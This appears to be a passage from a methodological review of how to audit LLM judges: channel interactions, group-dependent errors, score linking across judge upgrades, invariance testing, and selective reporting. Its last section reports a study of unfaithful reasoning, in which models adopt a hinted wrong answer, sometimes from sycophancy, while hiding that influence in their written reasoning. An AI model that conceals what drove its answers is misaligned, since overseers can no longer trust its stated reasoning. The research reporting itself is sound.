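Zhang and Li illustrate this with invented scores for a step in which an agent retrieves documents. The judge receives only the state of the task in the direct channel, but also receives a summary of that state in the other.

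| Channel | Before retrieval | After retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| With summary | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Retrieval raises the score by 0.6 in one channel and lowers it by 0.4 in the other, so it looks helpful in the first and harmful in the second. The interaction is −0.4 − (+0.6) = −1.0. Adding the summary raises the score by 0.7 before retrieval and lowers it by 0.3 afterwards.

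The audit needs all four scores. If the auditor skips the +0.1, the other three are compatible with any interaction *Ω*. A missing score of +0.1 would make *Ω* −1.0, +1.1 would make it zero, and +1.6 would make it +0.5. The same is true of the other scores, because changing any one of them changes *Ω* by the same amount, up or down. The auditor could fill the gap only with an assumption, and the usual one, that the channel adds a constant, is what the audit is supposed to test.

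Teams can easily end up with only two of the scores, for example by switching to a new version of a judge between the first measurement and the second. In the table, this would mean comparing the direct score before retrieval with the summary score after it. The result, 0.1 − (−0.2) = +0.3, is the sum of the direct gain (+0.6), the difference between the channels before retrieval (+0.7) and the interaction (−1.0). Two scores cannot separate these three effects, so the result looks like a modest improvement.

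Some conclusions hold even if the channels use different scales. Suppose an analyst multiplies each channel's scores by a positive factor and adds a constant, both of which may differ between channels. The constants cancel and every gain keeps its sign, but the interaction *Ω* can change sign. With gains of +0.6 and +0.4, *Ω* is −0.2, and doubling the second channel's scores changes it to +0.2. With gains of +0.6 and −0.4, *Ω* is negative whatever the factors. A finding that a step helps in one channel and hurts in another therefore holds after rescaling. The size of an interaction depends on the scales, so it is meaningful only if the two channels share one.

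### Reversed gains on PubMed questions

Zhang and Li applied the audit to 100 questions that an agent answered by searching PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Each run had 11 steps, which gave 1,100 transitions from one state to the next. The judge, a DeepSeek model, chose among four options for each question, three concrete answers and "none of the above". The score was the log-odds of the correct option, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of that option implied by the judge's output. A gain of 0.16 multiplies the odds by about 1.17. Each option appeared once in each of the four positions to cancel any bias toward a particular letter.

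As in the invented example, the direct channel showed the judge only the state, and the other channel added a short summary. A language model had written the summary from the same state, comparing the evidence for each option. The judge saw the full state in both channels, so the summary added no new evidence.

In the first round of scoring, 1,004 transitions had complete scores. The average gain was +0.163 in the direct channel and −0.160 with the summary. The team scored the same states and summaries twice more, and 975 transitions had complete scores in both repeat rounds. The sign of the gain differed in 48.3% of comparisons between channels, but in only 0.3% of comparisons between two runs of the same channel. If the signs in the two channels were unrelated and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would differ half the time. Many of the reversals were large, with about 31%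 of transitions having gains of opposite sign that both exceeded 0.20 in magnitude.

The 0.3% doesn't include variation between summaries, because the repeats reused the same ones. Part of the 48.3% might therefore come from the particular summary the model happened to write. This doesn't matter in practice for a team that stores one summary per state, but a team that writes a new summary each time would need a baseline that includes this variation.

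The individual transitions do not show that the summary generally lowers the value of a step, although the average gains suggest it. For 468 transitions, the channels disagreed in the same direction however the team paired the repeated runs. Of these, 218 had a positive gain in the direct channel and a negative one with the summary, and 250 had the reverse. The median interaction was close to zero, at +0.014, but the mean was −0.323 because the negative interactions tended to be larger in magnitude.

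The opposite signs of the two averages also depended on how often each option was correct. One option was correct in only five questions and another in only seven. When Zhang and Li gave the four options equal weight, the direct gain fell to +0.004, indistinguishable from zero, while the mean interaction remained negative at −0.213 (95% interval −0.343 to −0.090). The weights therefore affect the claim that steps help on average in one channel and hurt in the other, but not the sign of any individual gain.

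### Finding the cause

To trace the negative interaction, Zhang and Li looked at the retrieval step, where the direct gain averaged +2.580 in the 88 runs with complete scores. They paired the state before or after retrieval with the summary written before or after it, and scored all four combinations. This separates the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new summary. Replacing the old state with the new one while keeping the summary fixed raised the score by 0.224 on average, which was not clearly different from zero. Replacing the old summary with the new one lowered it by 0.915. The judge thus scored the correct option higher with the summary written before the agent had found anything.

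The prompts for the two channels were also worded differently, which could have contributed. The team therefore put three versions into one template. The gain from retrieval was +1.314 with no added text, +0.903 with lines quoted from the state, and −0.403 with the generated summary. Quoted lines reduced the gain, so added text matters even when it contains no new claims, but the generated summary reduced it far more.

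Telling the judge to treat the evidence as authoritative and the summary as advisory did not help in this template. The gain with the summary fell slightly further below zero, to −0.646. A similar instruction had raised the gain by 2.272 in another template, so the effect of such instructions appears to depend on the rest of the prompt.

The negative gain did not depend on one judge or readout. It persisted when either DeepSeek or GPT-4o answered yes or no for each option, while the gain with quoted lines stayed positive. But with equal weights for the four options, the GPT-4o results were too imprecise to show a direction. As in the example with three scores, one of the four combinations is missing: GPT-4o never used the original readout, so the effect of changing the readout might differ between the two judges.

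A likely explanation is that the summaries claimed support for an answer before the agent had retrieved any evidence. To test this, the team generated two sets of longer summaries, with a limit of 512 tokens instead of 128. One set used the ordinary instruction. The other added a clause that told the writer to use only information explicitly present in the evidence and to mark missing support as missing. Across 100 states before retrieval, a simple program found claims of support for at least one concrete answer in 97 of the ordinary summaries and in none of those written with the added clause.

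The source-only summaries also restored the positive gain. The agent found documents in 65 of the 100 retrievals:

| Text added to the state | Mean gain when retrieval found documents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | −1.915 |
| Source-only summary | +3.894 |
| Quoted lines | +1.453 |

In the 35 retrievals that found nothing, the source-only clause made no clear difference to the gain (−0.340, interval −0.987 to 0.284). Across all 100 retrievals, the clause lowered the score before retrieval by 6.402 and the score after it by 2.745. This would be expected if unsupported claims had inflated the starting score and left little room for real evidence to raise it.

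The repair restored agreement about the direction of the gain but not about its size, which still differed greatly between source-only summaries and quoted lines. With equal weights for the four options, the source-only gain was +0.235, and its interval included zero. The added clause also bans several things, including outside knowledge and clues from the wording of the question, so the experiment doesn't show which ban mattered.

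Zhang and Li did not check the original 128-token summaries for unsupported claims, so they have not verified that this mechanism caused the reversals in the main study. It could not explain all of them, because an inflated starting score lowers a gain, and 250 of the 468 consistent disagreements had a higher gain with the summary. The data come from a single workflow with one kind of agent, so 48.3% is not an estimate for judges in general.

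The four-score design also does not show which channel is right. The team compared the scores after retrieval with a separate record of which runs had succeeded. In randomly chosen pairs of one successful and one failed run, the channel with quoted lines scored the successful run higher 58% to 61% of the time, compared with 34% to 45% for the channel with the generated summary. However, the intervals for the quoted-line channel included or touched 50%, the result expected from guessing.

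### Errors that differ between groups

The same design works for any two groups, such as the outputs of two systems or a model's replies to two prompts. If trusted labels serve as one channel, the interaction is the error in the comparison, which equals the judge's measured difference minus the true difference.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a numerical example that fits a customer-support agent. An update raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 90% of the good replies and rejects 95% of the bad ones. The last column shows what happens if the judge accepts only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

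| | Old version | New version, same error rates | New version, 87% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| Good replies accepted | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Bad replies rejected | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Judged good | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Measured change (points) | | +1.70 | −0.25 |

When the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured improvement shrinks from 2.0 to 1.7 points but stays positive. If the judge accepts good replies from the improved version three points less often, the improvement appears as a decline, even though the judge is still right about 91% of the time overall. Testing more replies would narrow the interval around this wrong estimate without correcting it.

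Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general formula. If a share *p* of a group's replies is truly positive, and the judge has a false-positive rate *α* and a false-negative rate *β* in that group, its signed error is

$$b=\alpha(1-p)-\beta p$$

The measured difference between two groups is the true difference plus the difference between their signed errors. In the last column of the table, *b* is −4.45 points for the old version and −6.70 for the new one, so the measured improvement is 2.25 points lower than the true improvement of 2.0.

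Crayton tested this on six models that answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up prompts either asked a model to reconsider or pressed it, for instance by expressing confidence in its knowledge. A scorer that combined fixed rules with an LLM judge then flagged replies for unsupported claims. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, was 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 replies. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 replies) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another, although a joint test could not rule out equal rates under all six prompts.

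Rescoring replies from the same models to the same questions gives more direct evidence. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with the neutral prompt. According to a separate LLM rater, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Neither this comparison nor the two others reversed direction. Crayton had no human labels, so the study shows that the size of the effect depends on the channel but not which estimate is closer to the truth.

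Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions with an answer key and found a case where LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two LLM judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's.

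### Correcting the scores

If the judge's error rates are known, an analyst can estimate the true share of good replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula for this. If *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of good replies that the judge accepts, *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of bad replies that it rejects, and *p̂* the share judged good, the corrected share is

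$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the customer-support case, the new version's own error rates give the correct share, (0.583 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.87 − 1) = 0.65. But to save on labelling, a team may measure the error rates only on the old version and use them for both. The new version's corrected share is then 0.533/0.85 = 0.627, and the apparent decline grows from 0.25 to about 0.3 percentage points, because dividing by 0.85 magnifies the remaining error.

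The magnification can be large with a poor judge. When Fiedler used shared error rates on the biology questions, one estimate moved from −12.7 to −33.0 points and the other from −11.5 to −21.8. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, with one running from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ gave the best results. It starts from the average of trusted labels on a sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust that average. It recovered the right direction but overestimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

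Checking in advance that the judge is equally accurate for both systems reduces the risk but does not remove it. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges assessed them. Gemma still trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points in the uncorrected scores, with intervals that excluded zero. To measure a small difference between systems, a team therefore needs trusted labels on the comparison it wants to report.

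### Wrong conclusions from labelled data

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors change a research finding. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models and 199 prompts. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, it ran the same statistical test on the human labels and on the models' labels and compared the conclusions.

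For GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, the results were:

- It found a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none.
- It missed 31.7% of the differences that the human labels showed.
- It found a significant difference in the wrong direction in another 4.3% of those cases.

Baumann and colleagues average the false-positive rate with the sum of the other two rates and get 31%. This average was about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for randomly assigned labels. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true difference, so it can differ from the share of the 2,361 conclusions that were wrong.

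High accuracy did not prevent wrong conclusions. One task had an F1 score of 0.93 but an error rate of 50%. Errors that differ between groups would produce this result. For several models and tasks, the errors did more damage than random mistakes at the same F1 score.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, this happened for 69.7%. Some of these false positives are unavoidable, since running more tests makes at least one more likely. But a reader who sees only the final prompt cannot know how many others the researcher tried.

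Some of the "false positives" in these rates may be real but small differences, because the study counted a difference as absent if the human labels did not show a significant one. A conclusion close to the significance threshold can also change when only a few labels change, even if the labels are good. Relying on 1,000 human labels alone still gave an error rate of about 20%, because a smaller sample misses real differences. The study tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and larger models did better, so current models probably make fewer of these errors.

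### What to record

*LLJ Cards*, the documentation scheme by Chehbouni and colleagues, has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, criteria, prototyping, final pipeline and evaluation. The prototyping card is the most useful against selective reporting because teams use it to record which models and prompts they tried, what the results were, whether they changed their criteria afterwards, and why they stopped. No question is specifically about whether the judge's error rates differ between the groups in a comparison, although one calls for unaggregated results.

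Crayton and Fiedler fill this gap with their own checklists. Combined with the four-score design, they suggest that an audit should record:

1. The exact comparison, the population and weights behind it, and the largest distortion that the team would accept, all fixed before anyone sees the results.
2. Both channels in full, including any generated text that the judge saw and the model that wrote it.
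3. The individual scores of the matched items in both channels, with repeats and unusable replies, since averages can hide reversals.
4. The numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group, and who or what supplied the reference labels.
5. How the team chose the audited items. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.669 on a sample with many deliberately difficult cases, compared with 0.916 on the balanced one.
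6. What the confidence interval covers. As Messing points out, the usual interval ignores the choice of judge and prompt.
7. Every configuration that the team tried, including those it discarded.

A stricter safeguard against selective reporting is to commit to the prompt and the analysis, then run them on a model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model.

How much labelling an audit needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it has to detect. In Crayton's matched audit, two raters each labelled replies to four prompts for 300 model-question pairs, giving 2,400 ratings. Detecting a ten-point gap between false-positive rates of 20% and 30% would take about 292 truly negative replies per group.

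The record should end with a decision about the specific claim. Crayton proposes retaining it, qualifying it, rejecting it, or quarantining it because the audit cannot resolve it. A claim would be quarantined, for example, when two prompts do not measure the same thing. One of Crayton's prompts told the models to assume that the invented entity existed, so a detailed answer followed the instruction and was not a sign that the model had given in to pressure. Better labels would not make that prompt comparable with the others. A new judge version, prompt or set of models requires a new record.

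## Do scores carry over to another judge or another instrument?

A team that replaces its judge usually wants to keep using its earlier results. How much it can keep depends on which of three claims is true of the old and new scores.

| Claim | What it permits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | Keeping a conclusion such as "A is better than B" | Rank correlation between the two sets of scores for the same items |
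| Same scale | Comparing an old score with a new one, or keeping a pass mark | Linking on common items, then checking the result on other items |
| Same construct | Treating both scores as measures of one property | High correlations between scores for the same construct, and lower ones between scores for different constructs |

A claim in the table can hold even when the ones below it fail. For example, two judges can rank essays identically even if one scores every essay 200 points lower. And if the longer answers in a set also happen to be more accurate, ranking them by word count will give much the same order as ranking them by accuracy score, even though word count doesn't measure accuracy.

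### Rankings under another judge

When groups differ clearly, their ranking tends to stay the same when the judge changes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how often language models recognise named people, projects and methods. Three judges from different families ranked the groups in the same order, although one group's recognition rate ranged from 55% to 75% depending on the judge.

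The order of systems with similar scores is less stable across judges. On *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing workplace tasks, capable judges kept strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but the order in the middle changed more. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, three of the five models were each ranked first by at least one judge. A high correlation across a wide range of systems is therefore weak evidence that two systems with similar scores will keep their order under another judge.

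The correlation between two judges' rankings can also differ between measures in the same benchmark. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personalised AI assistants, replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6-sol as the judge. The two judges' rankings correlated at 0.91 on its main accuracy measure but at 0.66 on answerable questions alone. The 0.91 probably overstates the judges' agreement, because a keyword program scored the unanswerable questions both times.

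### Equal agreement, different severity

Severity doesn't affect a correlation, so a correlation can't show whether two judges use the same scale. In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Sunkavalli had twelve judges score each of 977 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam three times. Every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but one judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and another 189 points below them on a 1,000-point scale. This 219-point spread, mentioned in the first section, averages 44 points on each of the five graded competencies, slightly more than one 40-point grade.

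Each essay had only one human score, which came from a website that corrects practice essays. The quality of these scores affects the correlations but not the spread, which compares the judges only with each other. For comparison, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two trained raters had scored. The raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges would show a wider spread than two people even if they were equally consistent, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

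Sunkavalli also fitted a many-facet Rasch model, in which a judge's severity lowers the log-odds of each higher grade. Sunkavalli set severity to zero for the human scores to fix the starting point of the scale.

Suppose the human scorers are equally likely to give an essay 120 or 160 for one competency, so the log-odds are zero. If Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a severity of 2.34, gives one of these two grades, the chance that it gives 160 is 1/(1 + e<sup>2.34</sup>), or about 9%. For Llama 3.3, with a severity of −0.38, the chance is 59%.

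The model is most useful when judges have scored different essays, with only some in common. In this audit every judge scored every essay, so simple averages were enough to compare the judges' severity, and they ranked the judges in the same order as the model did. Sunkavalli warns that the five grades from a single reply were more alike than the model assumes, and uses the model only descriptively.

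A judge's severity depends on the channel and the task. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the order of the judges' severities almost unchanged (Kendall's tau 0.89), but rewording the English ones changed it considerably (0.56). LLM judges can also be more lenient than people. Sachdeva and Boudol placed their judges on a scale fixed by human ratings of hate speech, and every one was less severe than the median human rater.

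One judge's scores can need a different correction for each construct. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four recent judges with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.8 scored overall quality 1.17 points higher than the experts, but its scores for partnership between counsellor and client were on average 0.02 points lower.

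Adding or subtracting a constant would not have made the LLM judges' scores for overall quality match the experts', because the judges ranked the two kinds of session in the opposite order. The experts gave an average of 3.22 to sessions in which an AI counsellor followed a structured procedure and 2.39 to sessions in which the same model had minimal instructions. GPT-5.5 gave averages of 4.14 and 4.61, and Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 3.97 and 4.44. These averages cover only six sessions of each kind, and individual experts often disagreed.

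### Linking on anchor items

Linking needs anchor items, which both judges have scored. The invented scores below are for five anchor essays.

| Essay | Old judge | New judge | New score plus 100 | Linear conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 380 | 480 | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 440 | 540 | 500 |
| 3 | 600 | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 700 | 560 | 660 | 700 |
| 5 | 800 | 620 | 720 | 800 |

The old judge's average is 600 and the new one's is 500. Adding 100 aligns the averages but still puts the weakest essay 80 points too high and the strongest 80 points too low, because the new judge uses a narrower range. A linear conversion also adjusts the spread. With *M* for the mean of the anchor scores and *S* for their standard deviation, it is

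$$\text{linked score}=M_{old}+\frac{S_{old}}{S_{new}}\,(\text{new score}-M_{new})$$

Here the ratio of the standard deviations is 5/3, so a new score of 620 becomes 600 + (5/3) × 120 = 800.

Suppose the old judge would score a sixth essay 700 and the new judge scores it 500. Both conversions turn the 500 into 600, because they convert every 500 the same way. Linking therefore cannot recover the judges' disagreements about individual essays.

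Real judges have many such differences. In the essay audit, the anchors were essays with human scores, and Sunkavalli tested each conversion on other essays. The root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives large errors extra weight, fell as follows:

| Conversion | Anchor essays | Error (points of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant | 10 | 167 |
| Constant | 30 | 162 |
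| Constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |

With the same method, 30 anchors achieved about 95% of the improvement that 100 did. But even 100 removed only about a sixth of the error, so the paper's advice that 30 to 100 anchors recover "most of the recoverable error" is less encouraging than it may sound. Some of the remaining error is noise in the human scores. At this number of anchors, the audit can't establish whether the linear conversion or the constant is more accurate. A more flexible method that matches the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178. Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study, so they are exploratory.

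The benefit was much greater for decisions near a pass mark. With a mark of 600 and Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by the judge's. A constant from 100 anchors reduced this share to 10%, but the share with the opposite error rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

Correcting scores by a constant also means assuming that a judge is equally severe with weak and strong essays. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher with strong essays, and on a third they were harsher with weak ones. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of quality and come from the task on which the team will use the scores.

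Converting scores from one scale to another rests on an assumption when no items were scored on both. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, had this problem with human ratings, because a training programme had switched a question from five grades to four after 24 sessions and no session was rated on both versions. In an early version of their model, the correlation with the experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 depending on the conversion. They chose equally spaced grades, which gave 0.53, because this was closest to the correlation within each period (0.51), which does not depend on the conversion. A few sessions rated on both versions would have provided direct evidence of how the grades correspond.

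### What an upgrade changes

The essay audit included five changes of version. A negative number means that the newer judge gave lower scores.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (points of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had scored essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, equally good essays would have scored 133 points lower in the second year, or 13% of the scale. Linking each version's scores to human scores on 100 essays removed this shift on average, though a single linking would typically be off by about 7 points.

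Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change severity without changing agreement with the human grades, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Checking for a shift in severity was still the more efficient way to detect an update. Rescoring 20 fixed essays would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the study's account partway through, so a team should score its anchors with the current judge while that judge is still available.

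These were hosted models, so the shifts may partly reflect changes in the software that runs them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by using downloadable models with fixed weights. The judges scored proposals for machine-learning research, and the three upgrades had very different effects:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on weak and strong proposals alike.
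- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on strong ones, by 0.43. The average shift was only 0.11, and its interval included zero.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although its written reasons still differed from one proposal to the next.

Zhang and Yang call these changes of origin, order and resolution. Linking suits a change of origin. After a change of order, the team has to rescore the old items, and after a loss of resolution, it can't use the judge in that channel. Even for Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion fitted to all the proposals accounted for less than 8% of the variation across proposals in the gap between versions.

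They propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on anchor items before using it. The test checks whether more than half of the scores are identical, then whether the versions' rankings differ more than those from two runs of the same version, and then whether the judges disagree on more than 10% of the decisions at the pass mark. The test's categories can overlap. On the full set of proposals, the two Qwen versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.61 (Kendall's tau), lower than that between two runs of either version, so Qwen also meets the criterion for a change of order.

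Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing data from the three upgrades, then applied them to the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test indicated a shift that linking could reduce. On the larger set, linking lowered disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19%. The anchors underestimated the shift, giving 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the larger set.

Upgrading a judge may not make it more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 against human labels. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. Both were gains from increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, and also rose on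 votes from Chatbot Arena. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points in accuracy.

Two equally accurate judges can disagree on many verdicts, so they are not necessarily interchangeable. Yang and colleagues used a statistical test that compares how many verdicts a judge upgrade corrects with how many it makes wrong. If an upgrade corrects 50 verdicts and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same although 100 verdicts have changed. A different model performed best on each of the three sets of answer pairs, so there was also no single best judge to upgrade to.

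### Measurement invariance

Rankings and linked scales leave open whether two sets of scores have the same meaning. Psychometricians approach this through measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a position paper, gives William Meredith's definition from 1993. If *X* is the score, *ξ* the property it should measure and *g* a group of people, then

$$F(X\mid \xi,g)=F(X\mid \xi)$$

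In words, people with the same level of the property have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. When comparing judges, the items correspond to the people and the judges to the groups, so two equally good answers should have the same distribution of scores, whichever judge scores them.

Researchers usually test weaker versions of this condition. They model the score for each criterion *i* from judge *j* as

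$$x_{ij}=a_{ij}+b_{ij}\,\xi+\text{error}$$

where the loading *b* is how strongly the score responds to quality and the intercept *a* is its starting level. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of household water and energy use, explains the three usual steps:

1. Configural invariance requires the same criteria to group together for both judges.
2. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and then the relationships between the measured property and other variables are comparable.
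3. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and then averages are comparable.

Suppose one judge's clarity score is 1 + 0.8*ξ* and another's is 0.8*ξ*, where *ξ* is the answer's quality. The loadings are equal, so an improvement in quality raises both scores by the same amount. But the second judge gives every answer one point less, so scalar invariance fails. If that judge's scores on all the other criteria are also one point lower, the difference is ordinary severity, and linking can correct it. If the second judge's loading were 0.4, the same improvement would raise its score by half as much as the first judge's.

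Researchers test each step by forcing the relevant parameters to be equal and checking how much worse the model fits. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) did this for the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire. The comparative fit index (1 is best) fell only from 0.974 to 0.971 with equal loadings and to 0.964 with equal intercepts. The researchers concluded that comparing averages across the two languages was reasonable.

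That conclusion depends partly on convention. Requiring equal loadings raised another index, for which lower is better, from 0.031 to 0.055. The study of water and energy use allows each index to change by at most 0.01, a rule the translation would have failed at the second step.

### A multitrait-multimethod matrix

An invariance test cannot show that the shared property is the intended one. Two judges could have equal loadings and intercepts because both reward polish when they should be scoring accuracy. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for this by measuring several constructs, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

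The invented matrix below has two constructs, accuracy and clarity, and two judges. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which are the correlations between repeated scorings by the same judge.

| | Judge 1: accuracy | Judge 1: clarity | Judge 2: accuracy | Judge 2: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: accuracy | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge 1: clarity | 0.75 | (0.92) | | |
| Judge 2: accuracy | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.88) | |
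| Judge 2: clarity | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | (0.91) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, sets out Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a matrix. The reliabilities should be the highest values, as they are here. The two judges' scores for the same construct should also correlate well, which is called convergent validity. Here they correlate at 0.55 for accuracy and 0.60 for clarity.

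Discriminant validity requires these values (0.55 and 0.60) to exceed the correlations between different constructs. They exceed the correlations across judges (0.35 and 0.30) but not those within a single judge (0.75 and 0.70). Judge 1's accuracy score correlates more strongly with its own clarity score than with Judge 2's accuracy score. For either judge, a general impression of the answer may be influencing both scores, which is known as a halo effect. A team could not detect this from the 0.55 and 0.60 alone.

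Asking about each construct in a separate call may reduce halo effects. When Sunkavalli did this with six low-cost judges, the median correlation that remained between competencies after the Rasch model accounted for essay quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16. People show halo effects too, and a comparison on the same English essays found no credible evidence that the judges showed larger ones than trained raters.

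Convergent validity can be good for one construct and poor for another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared average human and LLM ratings of 300 samples of AI behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference.

The matrix is more informative when the methods are very different, such as an LLM judge and a panel of experts, because two LLM judges may make the same errors. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) applies the discriminant idea to the rubric. It adds impostor criteria, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field, and tests whether the scoring method ranks the genuine criteria above them.

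### Three measures of faithfulness

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that instruments with the same name can give different results. A model's written reasoning is called faithful if it reveals what influenced the answer. Young used 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open models, all from cases where the prompt hinted at a wrong answer and the model switched to it. A trace counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint.

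Young applied three classifiers to the same traces. One searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Another used the same patterns and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three LLM judges. The third was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. The overall rates of faithfulness were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (The figure for patterns alone is doubtful, because Young's separate rates for the five types of hint average to 81.9%. The comparisons below do not use it.)

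The 12.9-point gap between the panel method and Sonnet varied greatly with the type of hint:

| Type of hint | Patterns plus panel | Sonnet | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (an authority suggests an answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | +43.4 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 68.6% | 35.5% | +33.1 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | +9.0 |
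| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | +2.9 |

A typical disputed trace mentions that a professor suggested B, then gives a careful analysis that also arrives at B. The pattern search checks whether the trace mentions the hint, so it counts this trace as faithful. Sonnet checks whether the trace attributes the answer to the hint, and counts this one as unfaithful because it presents B as the result of independent analysis.

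The rankings changed as well. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67 (interval 0.16 to 0.90). No linking function could correct this, because a trace that mentions a hint without admitting its influence should get different labels under the two definitions.

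Young attributes the gap to different definitions, not to measurement error. The sycophancy counts fit this explanation almost perfectly. A trace that admits depending on a hint must also mention it, so Sonnet should accept hardly any traces that the panel method rejects. It accepted 2, while the panel method accepted 883 that Sonnet rejected. But across all five types, Sonnet alone accepted 722 traces, 297 of them with metadata hints. In some of those cases, Sonnet took a vague phrase such as "expected format" as a reference to the hint. A stricter definition does not explain these labels, so some of the disagreement is probably error by one classifier or the other. Young had no human labels to separate such error from the effect of the definitions.

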